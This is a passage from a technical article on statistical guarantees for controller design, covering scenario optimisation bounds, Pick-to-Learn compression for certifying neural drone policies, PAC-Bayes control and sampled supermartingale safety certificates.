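Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2022), in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, prove that this factor is unnecessary if the engineer repeatedly solves the program and removes its d support constraints until r samples are gone, where r must be a multiple of d. Unlike the older result, theirs does not require the final solution to violate every discarded sample. If the engineer removes 50 of the drone's 2,942 gust sequences, the older bound gives ε = 4.8% at β = 10⁻⁵, and the new one gives 3.3%.

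The improved bound does not guarantee a better plan. When a program has fewer than d support constraints, the method fills the rest of the batch to be removed with other samples, chosen by a fixed numbering. If only one gust sequence limits the drone's plan in each round, five rounds remove five sequences that limit the plan and up to 45 whose removal does not change it.

### Counting the support constraints afterwards

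The bound in the 2008 theorem depends on the total number of variables, d, even when only a few samples determine the solution. In *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, Campi and Garatti (2016) instead solve the program, count its support constraints and let ε depend on that count.

They test this by finding the smallest sphere that contains 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions. The sphere has 101 free parameters, so at β = 10⁻⁶ the 2008 theorem gives ε = 15.17%. Only 28 points lay on the surface, which reduces the bound to 6.71%. The true probability that a new point falls outside the sphere was 3.67%. Across 500 repetitions, the number of support constraints ranged from 20 to 43, and the bound held every time.

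The observed number k cannot replace d in the 2008 formula, because k depends on the data. The valid bound for the sphere is slightly higher than the 5.97% this substitution would give. The 5.97% would be valid only if the engineer knew before sampling that there would be 28 support constraints.

The current form of the bound appears in *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026), an open-source toolbox for convex scenario programs. With complexity k, the bound is ε(k) = 1 − t, where t solves

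(β/N) Σ_{m=k}^{N−1} C(m,k) t^{m−k} = C(N,k) t^{N−k}.

If only one gust sequence determines the drone's plan, then k = 1, and the same 2,942 samples give ε = 0.58% instead of 1%. The toolbox also lets a design violate some samples, with a penalty added to the objective. Those samples count towards the complexity, so the engineer does not have to choose in advance how many to discard.

The confidence level applies to the whole procedure, not to the particular complexity observed. Garatti and Campi construct a problem to show this in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*. The design must lie as low as possible while staying inside every sampled region. Most regions are V-shaped, and a small share q are U-shaped and lie lower. Two V-shaped regions normally determine the solution. A complexity of 1 occurs only if the sample contains at most one V-shaped region. The solution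 then violates almost all the other V-shaped regions, so its violation probability is at least 1 − q. Reporting a small ε after observing a complexity of 1 is therefore always wrong in this problem. But for q = 0.1 and N = 20, a complexity of 1 has a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, so these errors barely affect the overall confidence. Garatti and Campi prove that a bound conditional on the observed complexity needs additional information, such as a prior distribution for the complexity.

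### Scenario model predictive control

Model predictive control solves an optimisation problem at every time step. The controller plans a few steps ahead, applies the first input, measures the new state and plans again. For a linear system with convex costs and constraints, each problem can be a convex scenario program.

In *Probabilistically safe controllers based on control barrier functions*, do Nascimento, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2024) use this method to let four simulated drones swap places in a plane without colliding. They express safety through a barrier function h, which is non-negative exactly when the state is safe. For every sampled disturbance, the next state must satisfy

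h(next) ≥ (1−γ) h(now),

so the safety margin can shrink by at most a fraction γ in one step.

The four drones together have 16 state variables and eight inputs per step. Each of the six pairs of drones contributes one collision constraint, which the controller linearises around the current state. These constraints restrict only six independent directions in the space of inputs. This number, the support rank, replaces d in the average bound. A violation probability of 5% therefore requires 6/0.05 − 1 = 119 disturbance samples at each step. In the simulation, the drones swapped places without colliding.

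The guarantee bounds the expected share of unsafe steps. At ε = 0.05, a 90-step flight could contain 4.5 unsafe steps on average, so the guarantee gives no useful bound on the probability that the whole flight is safe. The guarantee is also an average over the sampled disturbances. Bounding the next-step violation probability by 5% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵ would require about 440 samples instead of 119. Every optimisation problem must also have a solution, a condition that do Nascimento and colleagues acknowledge is hard to ensure.

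### When the problem is not convex

Without convexity, the number of support constraints can be as large as N. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) shows a two-variable problem with six constraints in which removing any one changes the solution. Earlier work often relied on statistical learning theory, which bounds the error for all designs in a class at once. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) notes that such bounds usually require many samples and lead to overly cautious designs.

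Constraints that the solution does not touch can also affect it. Suppose the drone can pass a pillar on either side, and the left side is shorter. One sampled gust sequence would blow it into the pillar on every left-hand route, so the best plan goes right, where the same gusts leave it well clear of the pillar. The constraint from that sequence is inactive at the solution, but without it the plan would switch to the left. An engineer who counted only active constraints would miss it and report too small an ε. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as one reason why the complexity of a non-convex problem is hard to compute.

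Campi and colleagues replace the support constraints with a support sub-sample, which is any group of samples that reproduces the same solution. Their bound applies to any fixed procedure whose result satisfies every sample, including an algorithm that finds only a local optimum. If the sub-sample has k members, then

ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N·C(N,k)))^{1/(N−k)}.

For N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives 5.4% for k = 6 and 7.7% for k = 11.

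These values were unnecessarily high. Garatti and Campi showed in *Non-convex scenario optimization* (2025) that the main wait-and-judge results remain valid without convexity. The equation for t given above also applies to non-convex problems and lowers the two values to 3.1% and 4.0%. For the sphere in 100 dimensions, it gives the same 6.7% as the version that relies on convexity.

The remaining difficulty is finding a small sub-sample. Computing the complexity exactly typically takes time exponential in N, according to *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025). A larger sub-sample still gives a valid bound, so Campi and colleagues suggest a simpler search. It removes one sample at a time, solves the problem again, and restores the sample if the solution changes. This requires solving the problem N more times, and it may be hard to solve even once. The engineer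 also cannot choose N in advance to achieve a given ε, because no limit on the complexity is known until the data arrive.

When the uncertainty only shifts the limits of the constraints, Gallo and colleagues avoid the search. Each constraint then has the form g(θ) ≤ b, where b varies between scenarios but g does not. With q such constraints, only the smallest sampled value of each limit matters. Any design that respects these smallest limits has a violation probability at most that of the solution to a convex program with q variables, however complicated g is.

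They apply this to a day's schedule for four power generators, using Spanish demand data. The problem has 480 variables, 384 of which are on/off decisions. Computing a bound by removing samples one at a time took 4 hours and 33 minutes on average. Their method took 0.5 milliseconds and gave only slightly looser bounds. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶, the 24 hourly demand constraints require 533 days of data. A variant that collects data in stages needed at most 376 days in 100 trials.

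The drone's ten-second plan has the same structure, since the gusts shift its position by an amount that does not depend on the plan. The bound would therefore still hold if the thrusters could only be on or off, but not if a neural feedback policy replaced the plan. Such a policy reacts to states that the gusts have already altered, so the effect of the gusts depends on the network's weights.

### Why neural policies need something else

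The 2008 theorem does not apply to training a neural policy because the problem is not convex. Two sets of weights may both keep the drone safe while their average steers it into the wall. Training is also not guaranteed to find the optimal weights.

Even if the convex theorem applied to neural networks, it would require a very large number of samples. For a network with d = 100,000 weights and ε = 0.01, the binomial sum stays close to 1 until N approaches d/ε = 10⁷, and reaching β = 10⁻⁵ takes about 10.1 million samples. Testing the finished network supports the same claim after 1,146 fresh runs without a failure. The convex theorem is better suited to designs with few coefficients, including some safety certificates.

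Bounds based on observed complexity do not depend on the number of weights, but they require a small subset of the samples that is enough to reproduce the trained network exactly. Ordinary training passes over all the data many times, and leaving out almost any sample changes the final weights slightly, so the complexity is close to N and ε is close to 1. Compression methods such as Pick-to-Learn change the training procedure so that a small subset is enough.

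## Certifying a neural policy on the data that trained it

Suppose an engineer has 2,000 recorded gust sequences and trains a policy on a few of them. The engineer then simulates the policy under the rest and retrains it on those that make the drone hit the wall. After some rounds, no sequence outside the training set causes a crash. The held-out binomial test no longer applies, but the engineer can still bound the violation probability using k, the number of sequences that reproduce the final network, if the rule that selected them has a property called preference.

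### Compression and preference

A sample compression scheme has one rule that selects a subset of the data and another that rebuilds the design from that subset alone. In a convex scenario program, the support constraints are such a subset. If training on 40 of the 2,000 gust sequences reproduces the drone's network, the other 1,960 can serve almost as test runs, because the network can be rebuilt without them. The bound must still account for the fact that the engineer chose the 40 after looking at all 2,000.

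A selection rule has the preference property if deleting samples that it did not select never changes its selection. Paccagnan and Tirlea's *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (2026) informally describes such a rule as one that cannot "change its mind". Formally, if the rule selects T from a dataset U, it also selects T from every subset of U that contains T.

Suppose five flights stop at 88, 90, 91, 93 and 94 m. A rule that keeps the smallest and largest positions selects 88 and 94. It is preferent because it still selects them after any of the other three are deleted. A rule that keeps the median selects 91, but if 93 and 94 are deleted, it selects 90 even though 91 is still in the data, so it is not preferent.

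### From k to a bound

Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, proved that under preference the violation probability is at most ε(k) with confidence 1−β. Here k is the number of selected samples plus the number of unselected samples on which the design fails. The value of ε(k) comes from the same equation as in wait-and-judge optimisation. They also derived an explicit upper limit on it:

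ε(k) ≤ k/N + 2√(k+1)·(√ln(k+1) + 4)/N + 2√(k+1)·√ln(1/β)/N + ln(1/β)/N.

For N = 2,000, k = 40 and β = 10⁻⁶, the four terms are 0.020, 0.038, 0.024 and 0.007, which sum to 0.089. Campi and Garatti intend this formula to show how the bound depends on k, N and β, and advise against using it to calculate the bound. Solving the equation numerically gives 0.043, less than half the formula's value.

Reusing the training data loosens the bound surprisingly little. If a finished policy failed 40 of 2,000 fresh runs, the binomial bound would be 3.9%, compared with 4.3% when the training data are reused. With k = 0, the bounds are 0.69% and 0.83%. Campi and Garatti make a similar comparison under some additional conditions and conclude that holding data back for testing seems inappropriate in such cases, particularly when data are scarce.

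Paccagnan and Tirlea give a short proof that shows what preference contributes. Let φ be the probability that one new sample, added to the selected ones, changes the selection. When k includes the failures, any new sample on which the design fails changes the selection, so the violation probability is at most φ. Now let p(k,m) be the probability that the rule selects exactly the first k of the first m samples and that φ exceeds ε(k). Preference implies

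p(k,m+1) ≤ (1−ε(k))·p(k,m).

If the rule selects the first k samples out of m+1, it must also select them out of the first m, and adding the extra sample to those k alone must leave the selection unchanged. The second condition holds with probability 1−φ, which is less than 1−ε(k).

For each m, there are C(m,k) equally likely groups of size k, so the sum of C(m,k)·p(k,m) over all k is the probability of an event and cannot exceed 1. The equation for ε(k) can be written as

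C(N,k) = (β/N) Σ_{m=k}^{N−1} C(m,k)·(1−ε(k))^{−(N−m)}.

The bound is false with probability Σ_{k<N} C(N,k)·p(k,N). Substituting the equation for C(N,k) and applying the inequality repeatedly shows that this probability is at most β/N times the total of N sums. Each sum is at most 1, so the probability is at most β.

The same paper proves that this result is tight by showing that some preferent rules make the bound false with probability arbitrarily close to β. In the limit of this artificial worst case, the rule selects all N samples in a share 1−β of draws, where the bound is trivially 1, and the bound is false in the remaining draws. Lowering the whole curve ε(k) would therefore reduce the confidence, but a different curve may be lower for some k and higher for others.

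### Pick-to-Learn

*Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) notes that deep networks had no sample compression scheme until recently. Pick-to-Learn provides one by running a loop around an existing training algorithm. For the drone, the loop works as follows.

1. Start with an initial policy and an empty training set T. The policy may come from earlier work or from a few samples that do not count towards N.
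2. Simulate the current policy under every gust sequence outside T.
3. If none of these flights violates the specification, stop.
4. Otherwise, add to T the sequence with the worst violation, such as the one that pushes the drone furthest past the wall.
5. Retrain on T alone, and return to step 2.

At the end, k is the number of sequences in T. The final policy may still crash under some of them, but k already includes those sequences.

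The loop is preferent for any training algorithm that gives the same result whenever it receives the same T. Suppose someone deletes a gust sequence that the loop never selected and runs the loop again. In each round, the worst sequence from the original run is still available and still the worst, so the loop selects the same sequences in the same order, trains the same networks, and stops in the same round. The engineer must fix the random seeds in advance so that training is repeatable. Each round can start from the previous weights, because those weights also depend only on the sequences selected so far.

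Paccagnan and colleagues also let the engineer stop the loop after M selections and add the remaining failures to k, which helps when the last few failures are hard to fix. The engineer can also run the loop through all the data, compute the bound after every round, and keep the policy with the lowest bound. To keep the same overall confidence, the engineer must then use β/N instead of β in each round. For 2,000 samples and k = 40, this raises ε from 4.3% to 4.9%. Trying several training algorithms and keeping the best result requires the same kind of correction.

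### What the experiments found

Paccagnan and colleagues tested Pick-to-Learn on four kinds of problem. The first was to predict where a two-dimensional oscillator would be 100 time units after a random start. Each method had to use 2,000 simulated end states to construct a small region that would contain a new end state with high probability. Pick-to-Learn used 200 of the end states to initialise the region and the rest in the loop. At β = 0.01, its bound on the probability that a new end state would fall outside the region averaged 3.4%, which corresponds to about 36 selected points.

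They then compared the Pick-to-Learn regions with those from split conformal prediction, tuned to give a bound no better than this, and from the held-out test, tuned to give one no worse. The typical region had an area of 0.362 with Pick-to-Learn, 0.410 with conformal prediction and 0.406 with the held-out test. New end states also fell outside the Pick-to-Learn region less often than outside the others; for conformal prediction the rate was 2.3%. The other two methods had the advantage of trying nine ways of splitting the data and keeping the best. Their regions were still larger because the data reserved for calibration or testing could not help determine the shape.

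The second problem compared Pick-to-Learn with PAC-Bayes, which bounds the average performance of a randomly chosen policy. The task was to tune two numbers in a feedback law for a system with one state variable, and a run was a violation if its cost exceeded a fixed limit. With 128 noise sequences, the results over 10,000 repetitions were as follows.

| Method | Average bound | Measured violation rate |
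|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| PAC-Bayes | 35.3% | 17.9% |

Both bounds are far above the measured rates, partly because there are only 128 samples. The Pick-to-Learn bound is also loose because it counts a new sample as a possible violation whenever it would have changed the selection. This happens if the sample would have been the worst case in some early round, even if the final policy handles it well. The group also applied the loop to a neural network that steers two robots through a narrow gap, and computed bounds for it. The earlier PAC-Bayes study of the same task had reported no bounds, probably because of the computation required.

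For the third problem, a simulated drone with six state variables had to reach a goal region within 64 steps while avoiding obstacles. The comparison method estimates a finite model of the drone from data and derives both the policy and its guarantee from that model. Pick-to-Learn used the same kind of model, but only to design the policy. From 50 noise sequences at β = 0.008, Pick-to-Learn guaranteed a success probability above 64% on average, while the comparison method guaranteed 38%. The Pick-to-Learn guarantee applies only to the starting state used in the runs, whereas a finite model also gives bounds for other starting states. But the Pick-to-Learn guarantee remains valid if gusts at successive steps are correlated, and such correlation would invalidate a model that assumes independence.

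The last problem was to find one feedback controller for a system whose parameters are uncertain, given 10,000 random draws of them. A standard convex method looks for a single stability certificate that covers all the draws, but it finds none when the uncertainty is too large. Pick-to-Learn solves the design problem only for the few systems in T, so it can use a separate certificate for each. It produced controllers with informative bounds in 1,000 repetitions at a level of uncertainty where the convex method failed.

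These systems are small, and the experiments measure how well the method uses limited data, not whether it can certify very low violation probabilities. Later applications are similar. For example, *Pick-to-Learn Calibration of an MPC Policy for an Origin-to-Destination Flight Problem* (2026) uses the loop to choose two tuning parameters of a predictive flight controller under uncertain crosswinds.

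### How fast the margin shrinks

The bound consists of k/N plus a margin. For the 2023 bound, the margin shrinks in proportion to √(ln N/N) in the worst case. When an engineer counts the failures of a fixed policy, the margin shrinks slightly faster, as 1/√N. In October 2026, Garatti and Campi's *Learning by Compression* proved that preferent compression can achieve this faster rate too. With confidence 1−β, the violation probability is at most

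k/N + max(1/√N, 2 ln(1/β)/√N).

The 2023 bound divides β equally among the N values of m in the proof above. The new bound assigns all of β to a single value, close to N − √N, which removes the logarithm.

This settles a theoretical question but does not help with realistic amounts of data. For N = 2,000, k = 40 and β = 10⁻⁶, the displayed formula gives a bound of 64%, the sharper expression it is derived from gives 28%, and the 2023 equation gives 4.3%. Garatti and Campi acknowledge that their choice is usually worse at moderate N. For k = N/2 and the same β, the sharper expression gives a tighter bound than the 2023 equation only when N exceeds 10⁷⁰.

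They also prove that no valid bound based on k can be lower than k/N when β is below one half. An example with points on a circle shows why having no violations on the training data is not enough. The design is the smallest convex region that contains all N random points, but a new point on the circle falls outside it with probability 1. Every sample is a corner of the region, so k = N and the bound is correctly 100%.

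### PAC-Bayes control

The main alternative for neural policies avoids compression altogether. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, bound the average cost of a probability distribution over policies. For a network, this can be a Gaussian distribution for each weight. The engineer chooses a distribution P₀ before seeing the data, and training then produces another distribution P. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, then with confidence 1−β

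collision probability ≤ average collision rate in training + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/β)) / (2N)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution. If P₀ gives 50 policies equal probability and P puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. For a large network, the divergence can be much greater, which makes the bound loose unless P₀ was already close to a good policy. Training minimises the right side of the inequality directly, so the resulting P performs slightly worse on the training data but stays closer to P₀.

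Each sample here is a whole environment. In one experiment, a simulated ground robot had to drive for five seconds among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders, using distance readings in 20 directions. With 50 candidate policies and β = 0.01, Majumdar and colleagues obtained these results.

| Training environments | Bound on collision probability | Measured collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
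| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

Training ten continuous weights on 100 environments instead raised the bound to 22.4%, although the measured rate was about 7.5%. For a neural network that controls a robot arm, 2,000 training objects gave a guaranteed grasping success rate of 70.6% on new objects. For drone obstacle avoidance, 1,000 simulated environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and a real drone completed 18 of 20 trials.

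An extension covers new environments whose distribution is within a set KL divergence of the training distribution. With 5,000 environments and a limit of 0.0819, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3% for every distribution within the limit. On one such distribution, with larger obstacles, the measured rate was about 91.8%.

The basic guarantee applies if the robot draws a new policy from P for each run. It is much weaker for one fixed network, because an average collision probability of 10% is possible if nine policies in ten never collide and the tenth always does. Another version of the bound covers a single draw from P, with a confidence level that accounts for the randomness in both that draw and the data. Paccagnan and colleagues used this version in their comparison. Pick-to-Learn certifies one network directly, without needing P₀ or an average over many sampled networks.

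### Retraining and large k

With one selection per round, reaching k = 40 takes 40 training runs. Each round also requires a simulation under every remaining gust sequence, or about 81,000 flights in total for 2,000 sequences. Starting from the previous weights shortens the training, and a variant that adds several samples per round has similar guarantees. But if the engineer can generate new gust sequences freely, those flights are better used to test the finished policy on new sequences. For a policy that crashes on 2% of flights, 81,000 independent runs would give a bound within about a quarter of a percentage point of the true rate, even at β = 10⁻⁶. Pick-to-Learn is most useful when scenarios are scarce but replaying them takes little compute, as with recorded weather.

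On a difficult task, the loop may need to select many samples. If it selects 500 of the 2,000 sequences, ε is about 31%, however good the final policy is. If training never produces a policy that handles all the unselected sequences, the loop eventually selects every sequence and the bound reaches 100%. k/N can also fall slowly as data is added. Garatti and Campi cite a result for the smallest convex region around random points in a four-dimensional ball, where k grows as N^{3/5}, so halving k/N takes between five and six times as many samples.

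A good initial policy can keep k small. An engineer can first train a network on unlimited simulated data, then use it as the initial policy when running the loop on 2,000 recorded sequences. If the network handles all of them, k is 0 and ε is 0.83%. If it fails on a few, the loop repairs it, and the bound accounts for the repairs.

### Data from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from its own runs. Successive states in a run depend on each other, and every update to the policy changes the distribution of later runs. A million logged steps therefore can't be counted as a million scenarios, and setting N = 10⁶ in any of these formulas would produce a meaningless ε.

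The way around this is to sample whatever is random before the policy acts. Kong, Donovan and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn*, do this for a spacecraft landing under uncertain gravity. Each sample consists of a starting state, a set of gravity parameters and a complete noise path. They draw the samples once, then simulate every new policy on the same set. After each round, the sample with the worst violation determines how much to tighten the constraints in a simplified design problem. With 600 samples, they certified a violation probability of at most 4.9%. The simplified design method alone had underestimated the violation rate by roughly a factor of two.

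The training step inside the loop can also be reinforcement learning, as long as it uses only the selected scenarios from the dataset and can replay them. Replay is possible in a simulator with stored random seeds, but not on a physical drone, because the same gusts will not recur for the next version of the policy. Recorded wind can be replayed in simulation because the drone barely affects it. Recorded traffic is harder to reuse because other drivers would have reacted differently to a different policy.

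## Checking a safety certificate at sampled states

Engineers can also bound the failure probability without simulating any flights, by finding a certificate, which is a function V of the state that satisfies certain inequalities at every required state. There are infinitely many states to check, and when V is a neural network, a complete check takes a great deal of computation once there are about five state variables. Some methods therefore check the inequalities only at random states. This works with many more variables, but the resulting ε bounds the probability that a random state violates the inequalities, not the probability that a flight fails.

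### How a certificate bounds the failure probability

For a system in discrete time, V is a certificate with level b if

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every permitted start;
- V(x) ≥ b at every unsafe state;
- E[V(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ V(x) at every safe state, where E is the average over the noise.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value, so V is called a supermartingale certificate. The older term, barrier certificate, comes from the study of systems without noise.

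To derive the bound, follow V along a run and freeze its value once the run enters the unsafe set. Call the result M(t). It starts at 1 or below and its expected value never rises, so E[M(t)] ≤ 1 for every t. If the run has failed by step t, M(t) is at least b. Otherwise it is at least 0. Therefore

b · Pr(failure by step t) ≤ E[M(t)] ≤ 1,

and the failure probability is at most 1/b. This result is a form of Ville's inequality. Because the limit doesn't depend on t, it also holds for an unlimited horizon.

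Suppose a drone hovers 2 m from a wall. At each step it moves 0.1 m away from the wall with probability 0.6, or 0.1 m closer with probability 0.4. Let V = 1.5^(20−m) when the drone is m steps from the wall. V is 1 at the start and about 3,325 at the wall. A step away divides V by 1.5 and a step closer multiplies it by 1.5, so on average each step multiplies V by 0.6/1.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1. The crash probability is therefore at most 1/3,325, or about 0.03%. If the drone has unlimited room to retreat, this bound is the exact probability.

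For a reach-avoid specification, V must fall in expectation by at least a fixed amount at every safe state outside the goal. Since V is nonnegative, it cannot keep falling forever, so the run eventually reaches either the goal or the unsafe set. It reaches the goal first with probability at least 1 − 1/b.

Over a finite horizon of T steps, the same argument gives a failure probability of at most (1 + cT)/b even if the expected value of V rises by up to c per step.

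### Training a network as the certificate

A suitable V can rarely be found by hand for a complicated system, so learner–verifier methods train a neural network to be V. The learner adjusts the network until the inequalities hold at a set of sampled states. The verifier then tries to prove that they hold over the whole state space. If it finds a state where an inequality fails, the learner adds that state to its set and trains the network again.

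The verifier limits the size of the system that can be checked. One option is an SMT solver, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves that none exists. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong and colleagues note that these solvers scale poorly with the state dimension and that some return false counterexamples, which prolong training. Other verifiers divide the state space into cells and compute bounds on V in each one. For noisy systems in discrete time, some also have to divide the range of the noise.

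Kong and colleagues build the cell check into the training. Their systems run in continuous time, where the generator G[V] gives the rate at which the expected value of V changes:

G[V](x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ∂V/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ [g(x)g(x)ᵀ]ᵢⱼ ∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

Here f is the average motion under the policy and g scales the noise. The fourth inequality becomes G[V] < 0 outside the goal and the unsafe set. The formula for G[V] already averages over the noise, so only the state space has to be divided into cells.

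For each cell, interval arithmetic bounds V and G[V] over the whole cell. The training loss adds up the largest violations these bounds allow. Once the loss reaches zero, the inequalities hold everywhere and the certificate is valid. The bounds can be too loose at first. If V is at most 0.95 in a starting cell but interval arithmetic only bounds it by 1.2, the cell still adds to the loss. The algorithm therefore periodically splits the cells with the largest violations, and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the inequalities comfortably. Kong and colleagues prove that if a network satisfies the inequalities strictly, a fine enough partition brings its loss to zero.

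The same loss can train the policy, which affects only G[V]. Policies and certificates were trained together for four systems with two or three state variables, with a required reach-avoid probability of 0.95 (b = 20). The hardest system, a tilt-rotor aircraft that had to move from near-hover to forward flight, required 167,411 cells and almost 23 hours. Every simulated run of all four systems reached its goal safely.

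### Enforcing the inequalities at random states

For larger systems, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with random states. They first train the policy and V in the usual way, then freeze everything except the last layer of V. V's output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, so both V and G[V] are linear in the unfrozen weights. Maximising b subject to the inequalities at N sampled states is therefore a linear program, so the convex scenario theorem applies. If the policy or the earlier layers could also change, the problem would no longer be convex.

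The comparison of the partition and sampling methods used a family of systems whose dimension can vary without changing the form of the equations. A fixed policy pulls the state back towards the origin, and the noise grows with distance from it. The partition method had to certify a reach-avoid probability of 0.95. The sampling method used a million sampled states at confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹.

| State variables | Cells | Time with cells | Time with samples | ε with samples |
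|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 s | 92 s | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 7,319 | 640 s | 93 s | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 61,228 | 4,241 s | 31 s | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 342,208 | 114,282 s | 31 s | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | not run | not run | 94 s | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The partition method took almost 32 hours in five dimensions, but it handled more dimensions than the earlier method of Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, which trains V first and verifies it afterwards. The earlier method used 92,911 cells in two dimensions and ran out of memory in three. On a two-dimensional pendulum, however, it was about three times as fast as the partition method.

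When a certificate is checked at sampled states, ε depends on the number of weights in the last layer, not on the state dimension. The four- and five-dimensional certificates have 16 neurons in their last hidden layer, and the others in the table have 64. Adding a bias and b gives 18 or 66 decision variables, and the binomial equation then reproduces the reported values of ε. Optimising the last layer was essential because, in every case study, the network from ordinary training violated an inequality at one or more sampled states.

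Kong and colleagues draw 10% of their samples from the starting set, 10% from the goal, 10% from the unsafe set and 70% from the rest of the space. Each of the ten coordinates ranges from −100 to 100, and the unsafe set is a box in which nine of them lie between −100 and −80. This box takes up a billionth of the volume, and the starting set takes up about 10⁻¹³ of it, so a million uniform samples would almost certainly miss both.

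This choice changes what ε measures. With a total of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ under the weighted distribution, the inequalities can fail on at most 0.13% of the starting set, 0.13% of the unsafe set, or 0.019% of the remaining region, if all the failures lie in that one region.

### From most states to most runs

For the ten-dimensional system, b corresponds to a reach-avoid probability of 0.999994. Because ε describes randomly drawn states, adding it to the remaining 0.000006 does not validly bound the probability that a run fails.

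Let D be the set of states where some inequality fails. If the form of the network guarantees that V is never negative, and the run starts outside D, then

Pr(failure within T steps) ≤ 1/b + Pr(the run enters D within T steps).

The proof freezes V when the run enters D or becomes unsafe. Ville's inequality then bounds the probability of a failure before the run enters D, and the last term bounds the probability of any other failure.

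The sampling result limits the size of D but not its location. Suppose the engineer samples states uniformly, and let ρ be the highest probability density that the state can have at any step, relative to the uniform density. The probability of being in D at a given step is then at most ρε. Summing over the steps gives

Pr(the run enters D within T steps) ≤ T · ρ · ε.

Suppose a discrete-time system moves in an n-dimensional box with sides of length 1, and each step adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 to every coordinate. The peak density of the noise is (1/(0.05√(2π)))ⁿ, or about 7.98ⁿ, which is 64 in two dimensions and about 10⁹ in ten. For ε = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ and 100 steps, the bound is 83% in two dimensions, which is barely informative. In ten dimensions it is about 14 million, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

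Reducing ε by drawing more samples is not practical. To bring the ten-dimensional bound down to 1%, ε would have to be about 10⁻¹³. With 66 decision variables and the same confidence, that requires about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ samples. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of samples, a calculation that takes 94 seconds for a million samples would take about 4,000 years for this many.

The bound is so weak because a region with a small fraction of the volume can still be wide in ten dimensions. A ten-dimensional cube with a volume of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ has sides of length 0.41, which is more than eight standard deviations of the noise. If D is such a cube and the average next state lies at its centre, the run lands in D with probability 99.96%. In two dimensions, a square of the same volume has sides of length 0.011, and the probability is 0.8%. Real runs may never go near D, but the sampling result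 does not rule out that they do.

Even this bound is unavailable for continuous-time systems like those of Kong and colleagues. D could be a thin shell around the starting set, and a continuous path cannot jump over it, so every run that leaves that set might cross D, however small D's volume is.

Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the sampled guarantee is weaker than the guarantee from cells. They present the method as a principled way to verify high-dimensional systems, "albeit allowing a small chance of violation". That chance applies to a state drawn from their sampling distribution, not to a run.

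A limit on how badly the inequalities fail would make the certificate more useful. Suppose that only the fourth inequality fails in D, and that the expected value of V rises there by at most r per step. The failure probability is then at most (1 + r × expected number of steps in D)/b. In the ten-dimensional example, b is about 170,000. If this were a discrete-time system with r = 10, an expected 100 steps in D would give a bound of about 0.6%. But random samples alone cannot establish r, because it is a maximum over unchecked states. Methods that use bounds on how fast V and the dynamics can change between samples can supply such a limit, but the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the dimension.

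### Sampling only the noise

If the engineer knows the equations of motion but not the noise distribution, they can sample the noise and still enforce the inequalities at every state. *Inner Approximations of Stochastic Programs for Data-driven Stochastic Barrier Function Design* (Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues, 2023) does this for piecewise affine systems, which follow a different linear rule in each region of the state space.

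They scale the certificate B so that it is at least 1 on unsafe states and at most γ on starts. Its expected value may rise by c per step, so the failure probability over T steps is at most γ + cT. Since they cannot compute the expected value without the noise distribution, they require a stronger condition for each sampled noise value w:

B(next state under w) + ν ≤ B(x) + c at every safe state x.

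The scenario theorem then shows that this holds for all noise values except a share ε. In those cases, B could jump to its maximum M, which raises its expected value by at most εM. Setting the margin ν to at least εM/(1−ε) compensates for the jumps. If B is piecewise affine, a linear program can enforce the condition at all states at once.

The confidence level refers to the random draw of the noise data. If the data are representative, the probability of a violation is at most γ + cT from every permitted start, where this probability is taken over the noise in a whole run. The check covers the entire state space.

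A long horizon still requires a small ε. B cannot decrease from the state where it is lowest, so c must be at least ν, and the bound is always at least about Tε. For the drone's 1,200 steps, a bound of 3% requires ε ≤ 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. With 20 adjustable numbers and β = 10⁻⁶, this takes about two million noise samples. The method also requires known dynamics. Because ReLU activations are piecewise linear, a policy network that uses them fits this class of systems, but it can split the state space into a very large number of regions.

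### Sampling whole runs

An engineer could bound the missing term directly by simulating random flights, checking the inequalities at every state along each one, and counting the flights that enter D. But the same flights show whether the drone crashed, so the engineer could count crashes instead, without using a certificate.

*Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026) compares the two approaches. Each of its samples is a complete run from a random start, so ε bounds the probability that a new run breaks the certificate's conditions. A run that meets the conditions is safe, so ε also bounds the probability that a new run is unsafe. The theory allows noise as well, and the probability is then over both the random start and the noise.

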